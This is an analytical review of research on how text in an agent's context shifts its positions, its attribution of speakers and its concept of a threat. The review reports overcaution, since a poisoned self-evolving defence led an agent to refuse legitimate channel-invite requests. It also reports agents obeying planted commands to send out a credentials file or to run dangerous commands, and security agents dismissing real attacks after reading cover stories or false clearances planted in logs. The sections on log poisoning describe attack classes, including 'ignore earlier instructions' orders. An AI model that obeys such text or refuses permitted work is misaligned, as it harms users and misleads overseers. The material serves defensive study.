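Geng and colleagues used larger models and texts closer to an agent's ordinary reading, but did not look inside the models. They chose 14 books, speeches and policy documents, half conservative and half progressive, including works by Edmund Burke and Karl Marx and *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy programme of Project 2025. Between the two rounds of 51 political questions, each model did one of two tasks, without being asked to agree with anything. In the reading condition, it summarised one of these texts. In the research condition, it received only the title, searched the web and wrote a report.

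They also measured behaviour through tasks in which the model had to use tools. In one, the model staffed a border checkpoint, where it could inspect each application and had to approve or deny it. A second model judged which political position each choice implied, and counted turning away a traveller who lacked documents as support for stricter immigration controls.

| Model | Stated positions changed after reading | Behaviour changed after reading | Stated positions changed after research | Behaviour changed after research |
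|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

These totals are approximate. The appendix gives results for each text in four of the models, but these do not always average to the figures in the main table. They average 10.4% for GPT-5's stated positions after reading and 32.5% for Grok 4's behaviour after reading.

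Every model changed fewer of its stated positions after doing its own research than after reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the research software, which for copyright reasons tends to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. Agents that load entire pages or files may therefore change their positions more, as the models did after reading.

Arguments from another agent had larger effects. In a separate test on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions after a debate with another model and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts and data. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rates were 24.9% and 27.2%. The experimenters had picked questions on which the models disagreed, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversation.

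### How much of the change is noise

The reading and research experiments did not use a repeat run or an irrelevant text as a control. The appendix reports tests of whether the average share of changed positions is greater than zero. A share can't be negative, so a model that changed a few answers at random could pass. In AIhub's summary of the work, *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng cites the significance tests as evidence that the shifts are not noise, but tests against zero cannot show this.

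The results for individual texts are more informative because one book can serve as a control for another. GPT-5 changed 2.0% of its positions (one answer in 51) after each of the texts by Burke, John Rawls and Amartya Sen, but 31.4% (16 answers) after *Mandate for Leadership*. Random variation would have affected the answers after every book, so it must be small for GPT-5, and most of those 16 changes must come from the document's content. Grok 4's results are harder to interpret because it changed at least 13.7% of its positions after every text. Up to half of its 27.2% average could therefore be random variation or a general effect of long reading. The rest depends on content, since the figure reached 51.0% for two of the conservative texts.

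The direction of the changes also helps distinguish them from noise, which should produce about as many changes one way as the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grok 4's agreement moved away from its original positions by an average of 56.3 points after *Mandate for Leadership* and 54.7 after Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. After each of the seven progressive texts, it moved by about a point or less. Noise could not produce a movement of 50 points. The difference between the two groups may arise because the models started out leaning progressive on most questions, so they had more room to move after conservative books.

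Behaviour after research is the weakest of the four measures. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions, and Geng interprets such gaps as showing that an agent can deny any change in its views while acting differently. However, the topic of the research made little difference. GPT-5 changed about 9% of its actions after researching conservative texts and 11% after progressive ones, while Grok 4 changed about 21% and 26%. After reading, by contrast, Grok 4 changed about 48% of its actions when the book was conservative and 17% when it was progressive. A task with several tool calls and a second model as judge leaves more room for chance than a choice between two letters. Without a repeat run, much of the 9.9% and the 24.7% could be chance.

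Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used the kind of control that these experiments needed. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions and ran the model on each question 20 times with the words and 20 times without. They then resampled the runs without the words to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and subtracted that from the difference they observed. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points, yet its chance of getting an individual question right changed by 2.4 points on average. In the tenth of questions with the largest drops, it fell by 10 points. For the older GPT-5.4, the average change was 4.6 points and the drop in the worst-affected tenth was 26.2 points.

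So some answers change because text is present, whatever it contains, and the changes largely cancel out in the total. Exam questions, unlike political ones, have right answers, so Zhang's figures can't simply be subtracted from Geng's, but they do suggest that sensitivity varies between generations of models. Geng's experiments used models from 2025, so their percentages are not estimates for the systems companies use at the end of 2026.

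The AIhub summary also opens by stating that Grok 4 changed after "being trained on" 80,000 words. As the summary later makes clear, Grok 4 read those words in its context and its parameters did not change. If training had caused the shift, every later user of that model would have encountered it, whereas a shift that comes from the context ends when the context does, unless the agent has saved something from it.

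### From political positions to threats

Since the books also supplied facts and arguments, Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of relevant information from the effect of the text as a whole. They used six texts and ten questions, and blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, both when they were intact and when 200 sentences were missing. The researchers concluded that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic.

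Another part of the same experiment weakens this conclusion. When Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from a conservative text, it changed 76.7% of its answers, and with 50 it changed 90%. A small amount of relevant text was therefore nearly enough, and a long book can easily make the same point in more than 200 sentences. With three texts and ten questions in each group, a single answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The results could reflect either a change of criterion or learning.

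The border checkpoint case comes closer to involving a goal concept. Reading Burke or Marx doesn't affect whether a particular French business traveller has her documents, so the facts of her case stay the same. If the model would have admitted her before the reading and refuses her afterwards, it has either changed its rule for who qualifies, which would be concept shift, or begun to put strictness ahead of some other aim, which would be goal drift. To find out which, the experimenters would have had to ask the model separately whether she met the conditions for entry.

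Going by the Gemma experiments, a shift in what the agent means by "threat" would be more likely to appear in cases close to what it has just read about, such as sign-ins from hotels after a week of articles on stolen accounts, than in its general knowledge or even its judgement of obvious attacks. The company's engineers could therefore miss the shift completely if they tested only easy or unrelated cases.

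Those experiments also suggest that the agent's own words deserve more attention than the articles. Gemma changed far more after text it appeared to have said in earnest than after text it had presented as fiction. After compaction, a label such as "hostile" can remain in the context as the agent's own earlier judgement. Nobody has tested whether a log of past decisions affects an agent in the same way, and the models in which Liu and colleagues found no difference may be less affected.

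An investigator could apply the factuality method to "threat". She would give an open model the records from the 200-case test, each followed once by "threat" and once by "not a threat", and fit a direction that separates the labels the company considers correct from the incorrect ones. She would then have the model read a week of security news and recalculate the margin for some records about hotels and some about unrelated matters. If the margin fell only for the hotel records, that would be evidence that the reading had changed the concept inside the model, perhaps before any customer lost access.

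She could not rely on the margin alone, because the text a model reads may change what the direction measures. Lampinen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to influence Gemma's answers. Pushing the representations along a certain direction made the model more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when the context was empty, but more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation. A reversed margin could therefore mean that the model now sorts sign-ins differently, or that it sorts them as before but stores the result in another form. To tell which, she would still need the model's own labels from before and after it read the text.

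## User: whose words count as instructions

To repeat the before-and-after comparison for "user", meaning the person who instructs the agent, an investigator would first have to decide whether she is testing identity or authority. Identity is who a person is or who wrote a given passage. Authority is how far the agent should act on a passage because of where it came from. The two usually coincide, as when the security employee types "lock this account" and is both the user and the source of the instruction. But if she pastes in an email that she wrote last year, the words are still hers, yet they aren't an instruction. And if the company has told the agent to lock accounts only when a permission checker approves, the agent must follow the checker's answer even though no user wrote it.

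*IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting instructions, uses the same example and adds that a document in a tool result does not gain such authority just by claiming to contain an authoritative decision.

### An email, a web page and a note

Suppose the employee forwards an email in which a customer asks the company to unlock her account. Whether the agent should treat the customer's request as an instruction depends on what the employee typed above it. "Please sort this out" adopts the request, but "Is this genuine?" only raises a question about it. Even "Please sort this out" covers only what the employee could have had in mind. If the email also contains a request further down to turn off security codes for every account, the employee has not approved that by forwarding it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) draws the same limit, allowing outside content to guide the agent's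 work but not to authorise, by itself, a departure from the user's request.

A web page may address its instructions to "the assistant". That describes the agent, but a stranger does not become a principal by addressing it. The agent still has to follow some outside instructions to finish its job, such as those in a README file. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message telling the reader to confirm by entering a code sent to their inbox.

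The agent's memory might contain a note that "the user prefers new devices to be approved without checks". The agent wrote this note, perhaps after a remark by the employee or after reading a customer's message. The note only reports an instruction, so its authority depends on whether the employee really gave that instruction. A false preference can stay in memory for many sessions.

In each case the agent could correctly identify who wrote the text and still wrongly treat it as instructions, for example by recognizing that a customer wrote the email but doing everything it asks. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models might defer to tools in this way because of training, where a search result or program output is usually a better guide to the facts than the user or the model's own recall. A model that learns to trust tools about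 facts may also start to follow instructions in their output.

### How role probes work

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell set out to measure whom a model takes to be speaking. For each model, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it conversation, and made a copy of each under the tags for each role. They recorded the model's representation of every word, leaving out the tags themselves, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which tag surrounded it. The result is a role probe. For a token t with representation hₜ, it gives

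Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

the probability that the token is user text, judging by the representation alone. Toolness and Systemness are the same measure for tool results and system instructions.

The wording was identical in every copy, so the probe could not learn that users tend to ask questions or write informally. It could learn only the difference a tag makes inside the model, and should therefore detect only the tag.

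The researchers then applied the probes to the messages people had written in 200 real conversations, first under the correct user tag and then with the whole conversation under a tool tag. If the models relied on the tag, Userness would fall to nearly zero under the tool tag and Toolness would rise to nearly 100%.

| Model | Userness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
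|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Text in a user's style registered as user text in all four models, even inside a tool result. In a separate conversation about growing tomatoes, the user's messages scored 75% on Userness with every tag removed and 74% with the correct tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that "tagged as the user" and "sounds like the user" lead to the same internal feature, and that style affects it more. They use the term role confusion for the result, in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

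A whole conversation is unusual in a tool result and has more signs of a human speaker than one sentence in an article. In 100 attacks that hid a request in a web page, the request averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness, so the confusion was substantial but less complete. The four models in the table are also small by late-2026 standards.

### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion predicts obedience. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarise and a folder containing a file of mock credentials. The page contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. The researchers placed the same command in 212 different framings. Some stated that the text came from the user, some that it came from a tool, and others imitated the message formats of other models or gave no sign of a role. The researchers measured the Userness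 of the command without the framing around it.

Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. The model had treated a plain statement on a stranger's web page as evidence of who was speaking.

Those framings might have been better attacks for some unrelated reason, so the researchers fitted a model that takes the declared role into account:

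log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if declared as user) − 0.64 (if declared as tool).

Among commands declared as tool output, the predicted success rate rises from about 10% to about 55% as Userness rises from 10% to 50%. The label also matters, since at the same Userness a command declared as the user's has more than four times the odds of success of one declared as a tool's. Either the probe misses part of how the model identifies the speaker, or the label also affects the model in some other way.

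The experiment used an unusually easy target. In an earlier test of six models, ordinary injections of this type succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other five, including gpt-oss-120b. But the two gpt-oss models have almost the same Userness under the tool tag. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts, but it suggests that a model can misread the source of a command and still refuse it. Ye and colleagues attribute such refusals to memorisation. On their account, the model has learned that requests for secret files are typical of attacks, so it refuses them whoever seems to be asking. That defence fails when an attacker finds an unfamiliar wording. In their extended account of the work, they cite tests from May 2026 in which automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

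### Shortcuts that models learn in place of roles

In ordinary training data, text under the user tag nearly always sounds like a user, so a model can predict equally well from the tag or the style. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a model learns the wrong cue. In the paper's setting, the model should obey only system instructions and treat everything from the user as material to work on.

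Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as either a request or material to work on. The model became much better at resisting attacks, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user roles. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%.

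The retrained model relied on another shortcut, treating whatever came closest to the start of the text as the instruction. In a test where the attacker tried to dictate the first word of the answer, the model resisted every time. After the researchers put a few generic sentences before the system instruction, it resisted less than half the time. To check that the cause was distance and not the added sentences, they changed only the position numbers that tell a model where each token is. The failure gradually returned as the instruction's number moved further from the start. Training with a wide gap between the position numbers for system text and user text helped against some attacks, but raised Llama's resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%.

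Ye's probes support this. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the context registered as almost 100% system text, while a correctly tagged system message inserted at the hundredth token registered as 5%. Companies normally put their instructions first, so this reliance on position often helps them. A tag may help much less when the harness adds an instruction in the middle of a long task.

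Wang and colleagues also found that security training can make a model less sensitive to where an instruction comes from. They trained GPT-3.5 to prioritize system instructions, and tested it before and after with a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. Before training, the model refused the restricted request 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system instructions, where it had authority. After training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. If the sentence had been tested only in the user's message, the model would have looked secure both before and after training.

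### Is injection a mistake about the source?

Ye and colleagues' explanation of prompt injection can be set out as an argument:

1. A model follows text that it attributes to the user, and treats text that it attributes to a tool as information.
2. It attributes text partly by style and by what the text says about its own origin, and these cues can outweigh the tag.
3. An outsider who writes a web page controls those cues but cannot write the tags.
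4. The outsider can therefore produce text that the model attributes to the user.
5. When the model obeys an injected command, it does so because it has made this mistake.

The probe results support the claim about cues, and nobody disputes that outsiders control the wording of their own pages. The disagreement is over why the model follows commands in those pages. The rival explanation is that the model's representations contain the information that the command came from a page, and this information could affect what the model does, but it follows the command anyway, perhaps because the command seems useful or because following instructions is what it does most.

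The main evidence for the rival reading comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, on tasks where some tool results contained a planted command. They used a probe to predict, from the model's representation just before it began to reply, whether the latest result contained such a command. On tasks, attacks and instructions that were new to the probe, its AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random case with a planted command higher than a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal was strong even in models that often obeyed the planted commands.

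Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, break down 634 turns in which the probe correctly raised an alarm for one of these models, Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk, but its next action showed no defence against it. These turns are hard to explain as mistakes about who was speaking. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not mention the risk.

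However, the probe may respond to wording typical of attacks, which a model could register while still attributing the command to the user. Dong and colleagues came closer to testing whether models know the command's source by having them choose between paired statements about their situation. Qwen3-8B's preference for the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond identified the injected cases with an AUROC of 0.947. The model could evidently tell where the command was when asked, but the question may have prompted it to make a distinction it would otherwise have missed.

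Gupta and Tembey's own experiment favours Ye's account. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two other open models and compared the successful ones with the failures. In the Qwen model, a detector trained to notice injections separated failed attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.898, but successful ones with only 0.637. A version of the role probe that measured Systemness scored 0.631 for failed attacks and 0.822 for successful ones. So the model tended to resist when it registered an attack, and to obey when the planted text resembled a trusted role. In the Gemma model the role probe's advantage was much smaller, at 0.757 and 0.802. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the successful attacks may also have differed in wording or length.

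Other work also separates detection from compliance. *BASIS* (2026) trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would comply. Gupta and Tembey report that the detection probe detected injections perfectly but reached only 0.707 at predicting compliance. *Who is In Charge?* found that models almost always obeyed instructions that appealed to majority opinion, although the internal signs of a conflict were weaker than when system and user instructions clashed. The rival reading would fit better if those signs had been strong.

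### Source and authority inside the probe

Charles Ye (charlescye on the forum LessWrong) argues that the experiment with the fixed command shows that high Userness causes obedience. He reasons that obedience cannot have produced the high Userness, because Userness was measured before the model replied. A hidden cause of both would have to vary with the real tags when the words stay the same, respond to false declarations, and affect compliance. Ye thinks anything that meets all three conditions must be role identity or a part of it.

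In training, a user tag marks who is speaking and also signals that the model should follow the words, so a probe trained on tags cannot separate identity from authority. A high Userness score might mean that the model attributes the command to the user. It might equally mean that the model still registers the page as the source but gives the command a user's authority, which is all the rival reading requires. Ye has wondered in the same discussions whether separate roles for source and security would help. Developers could then mark identity and authority independently, and a probe could learn them separately.

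Ye and colleagues had found the same link between confusion and success when injected text imitated a model's own reasoning. Mogford, a professional security tester, reproduced the main results on a single graphics card, then altered the model's representations during this kind of attack to test whether the confusion causes the success. Pushing the representations along the probe's direction barely changed how often the model complied. Pushing them along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to answer the question. Replacing the representation of the whole injected passage cut the success rate from 75% to 25% on 16 requests, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford left the question open.

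In reply, Ye agreed that the probe measures a consequence of the model's judgement about role and does not locate the feature that drives that judgement. A better method may be to take the difference between a command's representations under a user declaration and under a tool declaration, and steer the model along that difference. Early results from this method, also with gpt-oss-20b, support a causal link, but they don't separate identity from authority because the declarations change both.

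Passages whose tag and authority differ would be more informative. The employee could quote a stranger's command in her own message and ask for a translation, so that the command has the user tag but no authority. A permission checker's ruling could have the tool tag, with authority delegated by the company. If Userness were low for the quotation and high for the ruling, the probe would be tracking authority. The investigator could also ask the agent who wrote each passage. An agent that names the right author and obeys anyway fits the rival reading, while one that names the employee has mistaken the source.

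Both explanations probably hold, for different attacks and different models. False cues about the speaker clearly raise compliance in gpt-oss-20b, and Qwen3-8B clearly sometimes detects a risk and proceeds anyway. The company would need to know which is happening, because clearer labels on outside text would help an agent that mistakes the source but do little for one that identifies the source but ignores it. When Dong and colleagues used their probe to trigger a short reminder about injections in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. One would expect this drop if the model had the information and was not using it, although the reminder also added information.

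### One misread passage or a changed concept

If Ye and colleagues are right, an agent that reads a malicious page does not undergo concept shift, because its criterion for "user" is the same before and after. The criterion was already bad because it treated text that sounds like the user as the user's, and the page took advantage of this. The agent ends up with a false belief about who wrote one passage, much as it might believe that a named person is an attacker because somebody posted a lie about her.

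Concept shift would appear in how the agent handles other passages. Suppose the security agent reads an article arguing that a company really works for its customers, and that agents should therefore carry out customers' requests. The agent then starts to obey customer emails that don't try to sound like the employee. It may still attribute every email correctly, but its rule for who has authority has changed.

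An investigator could test for this with 100 short requests whose authors and permissions are on record. The agent would say who wrote each request and decide whether to act on it, both before and after reading a page. The test would use the same controls as the 200-case test.

| What the page did | Authors the agent names for the 100 requests | Requests it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Passed off one passage as the user's | Same as before | Same as before |
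| Changed the agent's criterion for identity | More requests attributed to the user | More, mainly those it now attributes to the user |
| Changed the agent's criterion for authority | Same as before | More, including some it attributes to outsiders |

Repeating the test with the page removed would show whether the change lasts, for example through a saved note.

The role-probe experiments measured only the planted command, not how the agent treated unrelated requests afterwards, so they cannot show a shift of this kind. Two informal observations by Ye and colleagues suggest that one is possible. They noticed that swearing in an injected command makes it more effective, especially if the real user has sworn earlier in the conversation. The style that the model treats as the user's may therefore depend on what it has already read, and a planted passage that it accepts as the user's could change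 that style further. Ye and colleagues also describe a known fault in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. The agent can then act on permission that nobody gave, even with no outsider involved.

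## Threat: security agents that learn the category from hostile material

A company can tell its agent to disregard requests in strangers' emails, but a security agent needs what attackers write as evidence. When someone tries to break into an account, the log records the username they tried, the web address they requested and the name their software gave, all of which the attacker chooses. The agent has to read those entries to decide whether the sign-in is a threat, so it also reads anything else the attacker has put in them.

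Attackers can easily get text into logs. Someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that an agent will retrieve it, but *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a monitored service logs the request that carries the attack. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) adds that any customer can write to a company's error logs by submitting something that makes the software fail, since the error message usually repeats the input.

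*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes one way for an agent to read hostile material. One call to a language model chooses searches to run on the logs, another summarises the results, and a third decides whether the alert is malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of more investigation. Most of the searches come from a fixed list, which limits what the agent can do, but the model still decides what counts as "malicious". The third call receives only the summary, so an attack that the summary leaves out cannot affect the verdict.

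### Too narrow and too broad

The agent mistakes attacks for ordinary activity if its concept of a threat becomes too narrow, and blocks legitimate customers if the concept becomes too broad. Suppose it judges 10,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious. If it detects 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events, it catches 18 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms. The table compares these results with those for a broader and a narrower concept, changing one rate at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

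| Concept of a threat | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 18 | 2 | about 100 | 15% |
| Broader | 90% | 5% | 18 | 2 | about 500 | 3% |
| Narrower | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | about 100 | 9% |

In practice a broader concept would probably catch an extra attack or two, and a narrower one would raise fewer false alarms. But harmless events outnumber attacks by about 500 to 1, so the false-alarm rate has far more influence on what the company's staff see. If b is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

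share of alarms that are attacks = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 15% to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 64%. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit intrusion detection systems.

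*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the same result in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Fixed patterns of known attacks detected 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they detected 1%.

The two errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. An analyst who reads a false alarm can close it, but a dismissed alert may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes. If the agent can lock accounts on its own, a false alarm shuts out a customer before any analyst has read it.

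### Log text that hides an attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested how often planted text would lead a model to pass over an attack. They generated logs of several kinds of intrusion, such as attempts to sign in with stolen passwords, and added text of four classes:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign
- a false claim that someone in authority had already cleared the entry
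- an imitation of the log's own format that seemed to close the entry and give a final verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers compared four set-ups: no defence; tags around each field with a warning that the contents were untrusted; the same tags plus a filter for suspicious phrases; and the tags plus a fixed set of permitted outputs. Each of the 48 combinations used 200 logs, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, with planted text only in the malicious ones. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the entry benign, omitted or played down the intrusion in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

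Direct orders never changed a label and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. The orders disguised as encoded data never succeeded. The other two classes worked much better:

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated format | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
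| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated format | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, imitated format | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Across all tasks and classes, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs. But against a false claim of authority, adding fixed outputs to the tags raised the share of wrong labels from 15% to 33%, a difference that chance would not easily produce with 120 logs.

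Summaries were the weakest point. The misleading ones rarely called the attack benign outright. Most left it out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a company searching them for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. In the arrangement that Eilertsen and colleagues describe, the model giving the verdict would have had only the summary to judge from.

The model mislabelled single events, which doesn't show that its concept of a threat had narrowed. It judged each entry separately, and the planted text concerned only the entry that contained it. A false clearance is a false claim about the facts, since "benign" could be the right label under the company's own rule if an administrator really had approved the activity. The model labelled none of the malicious entries in the two unsuccessful classes benign, so those classes serve as a rough control.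 It could evidently still recognise the attacks, unless the planted orders themselves made the entries look more suspicious.

To test whether planted entries change the agent's concept of a threat, an investigator would put them in the context and then ask the agent about attacks that contain no planted text. This test matters in the account-protection case because the agent reads several hundred log lines at once, so a line written by one attacker could affect how it judges another attacker.

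### Newer models and cover stories

Attack results from one generation of models are weak evidence about the next. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier research, which predicted that direct orders would change 92% of labels when there was no defence, but they actually changed none.

Shah planted commands in cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate and fix a fault. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These rates measure obedience, not what a model counts as a threat. Planted text can also affect a model that doesn't obey it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous in 19.4% of these trials, and in none of the trials with harmless logs.

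Canale's experiments come closer to the question, because the model had to decide which alerts to dismiss. They used two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the current Gemini 4, set to a low level of reasoning. Fixed orders planted in the logs led Flash-Lite to dismiss one attack and Gemini 4 to dismiss none. Canale then had another model write the planted text and try again after seeing only the verdict. Flash-Lite dismissed 22% of the targeted attacks after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4, tested on only 24 attacks, dismissed 17% after one attempt and no more within four.

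The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Warning the agent to treat log fields as data gives little protection, because it can treat a cover story as data and still believe it. As with the false clearances, an agent that accepts a cover story has the facts wrong, and the company could fix this by having the agent check the claim against the company's repair records.

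Models also miss many attacks when nobody has planted hostile text. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day in Canale's simulation, but it dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts to agents of five standard designs, and every design missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from attacks. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, as if a lack of records ruled out an attack. Nearly all of these attack alerts came from scans of a web server, so the rates may not hold for other intrusions. Still, a company that discovers a missed attack can't assume that hostile text caused it.

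Training can also move the boundary. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for dismissing a false alarm, −1 for dismissing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for dismissing it and 0.5p for sending it on. Dismissing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that learned this reward perfectly would dismiss an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

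In all six training runs, the share of attacks the model dismissed, among kinds it had not seen, rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects the reward caused this but could not confirm it, because a penalty five times as large gave mixed results. The model's idea of an attack narrowed through training rather than reading, so this is not concept shift, but a customer whose account was broken into would see no difference.

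### A defence that writes its own rules

Suppose a thief gets into an account and registers a new phone. An agent that learns from this might conclude that new phones are a threat. It would stop the next thief who did the same, but also lock out every customer who buys a new phone.

Security software had this problem before language models. Some systems in the 2000s watched for new computer worms and automatically wrote signatures, which are patterns for a filter to block. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described how an attacker could cause such a system to write signatures that matched legitimate traffic.

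Language-model agents now have defences that learn in a similar way. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built one called SED, which leaves the model's parameters alone and works through stored text:

1. When the agent finishes a task, a judge, which is a separate call to a language model, reads the record of its actions and tool results and decides whether they did harm. If they did not, SED stores nothing.
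2. If they did, another call writes up to three rules. Each rule has a name, a description, a scope, a list of signs to look for, a list of responses and a note on the harm.
3. An organiser compares each new rule with the stored ones. It may merge two rules or write a general rule that covers several specific ones.
4. Before a later task, SED picks the three rules whose text is closest to the request and adds them to the system prompt as mandatory security rules, along with the general rules above them.

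An outsider's text can therefore shape an instruction in the most trusted part of the agent's context, although other model calls process the text first. SED works well against the attacks it learns from. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tool-using tasks with planted instructions, it cut the attack success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash from 49.0% to 0.42% and left success on ordinary tasks unchanged. HARD, proposed by Ruan and colleagues, also rewrites its own defences after observed failures.

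### One attack, and colleagues locked out

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested whether an attacker could turn this learning against the people it protects. Their agent ran Nemotron, an open 30-billion-parameter model, in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, placing it in material the agent would read. The agent obeyed, the judge correctly found harm, and SED then wrote rules. A good rule would have forbidden membership changes prompted by outside content, but some of SED's rules treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

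The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate requests to invite people or add them to channels, repeating the whole experiment ten times. An agent whose SED memory lacked this episode completed all 50 requests. After the episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 (36%) and refused at least one request in every run. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52%. The comparison agent's memory contained one ordinary attack, so merely having learned something does not explain the difference.

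The agent still succeeded every time on unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. A company that counted blocked attacks, or tested its agent on general office work, would have concluded the defence was working perfectly.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, and all of them failed:

| Attempt | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Getting the attacker's instruction copied into a stored rule | The rule writer described the attack in general terms and did not copy its text |
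| Flooding the memory to crowd out a useful rule | SED retrieves rules by relevance, so the useful one still ranked high |
| Adding related rules so that the organiser would merge them into an unsafe one | The organiser kept or strengthened the protective rule |
| Planting false reports that harm had occurred | The judge looked at what the agent had done, and the reports fooled it in none of ten cases |
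| Splitting a harmful act into innocent-looking steps | The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases |

The attack succeeded without having to deceive the judge, because the agent really had added an outsider. The error arose when SED generalised from this one example, which fits a rule against obeying outside content, a rule against admitting outsiders and a rule against changing membership at all. The record does not show which rule is right. *OEP* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents that learn from their own work on mathematics, medical questions and tool use, where experiences that are correct in one case become biased lessons for others.

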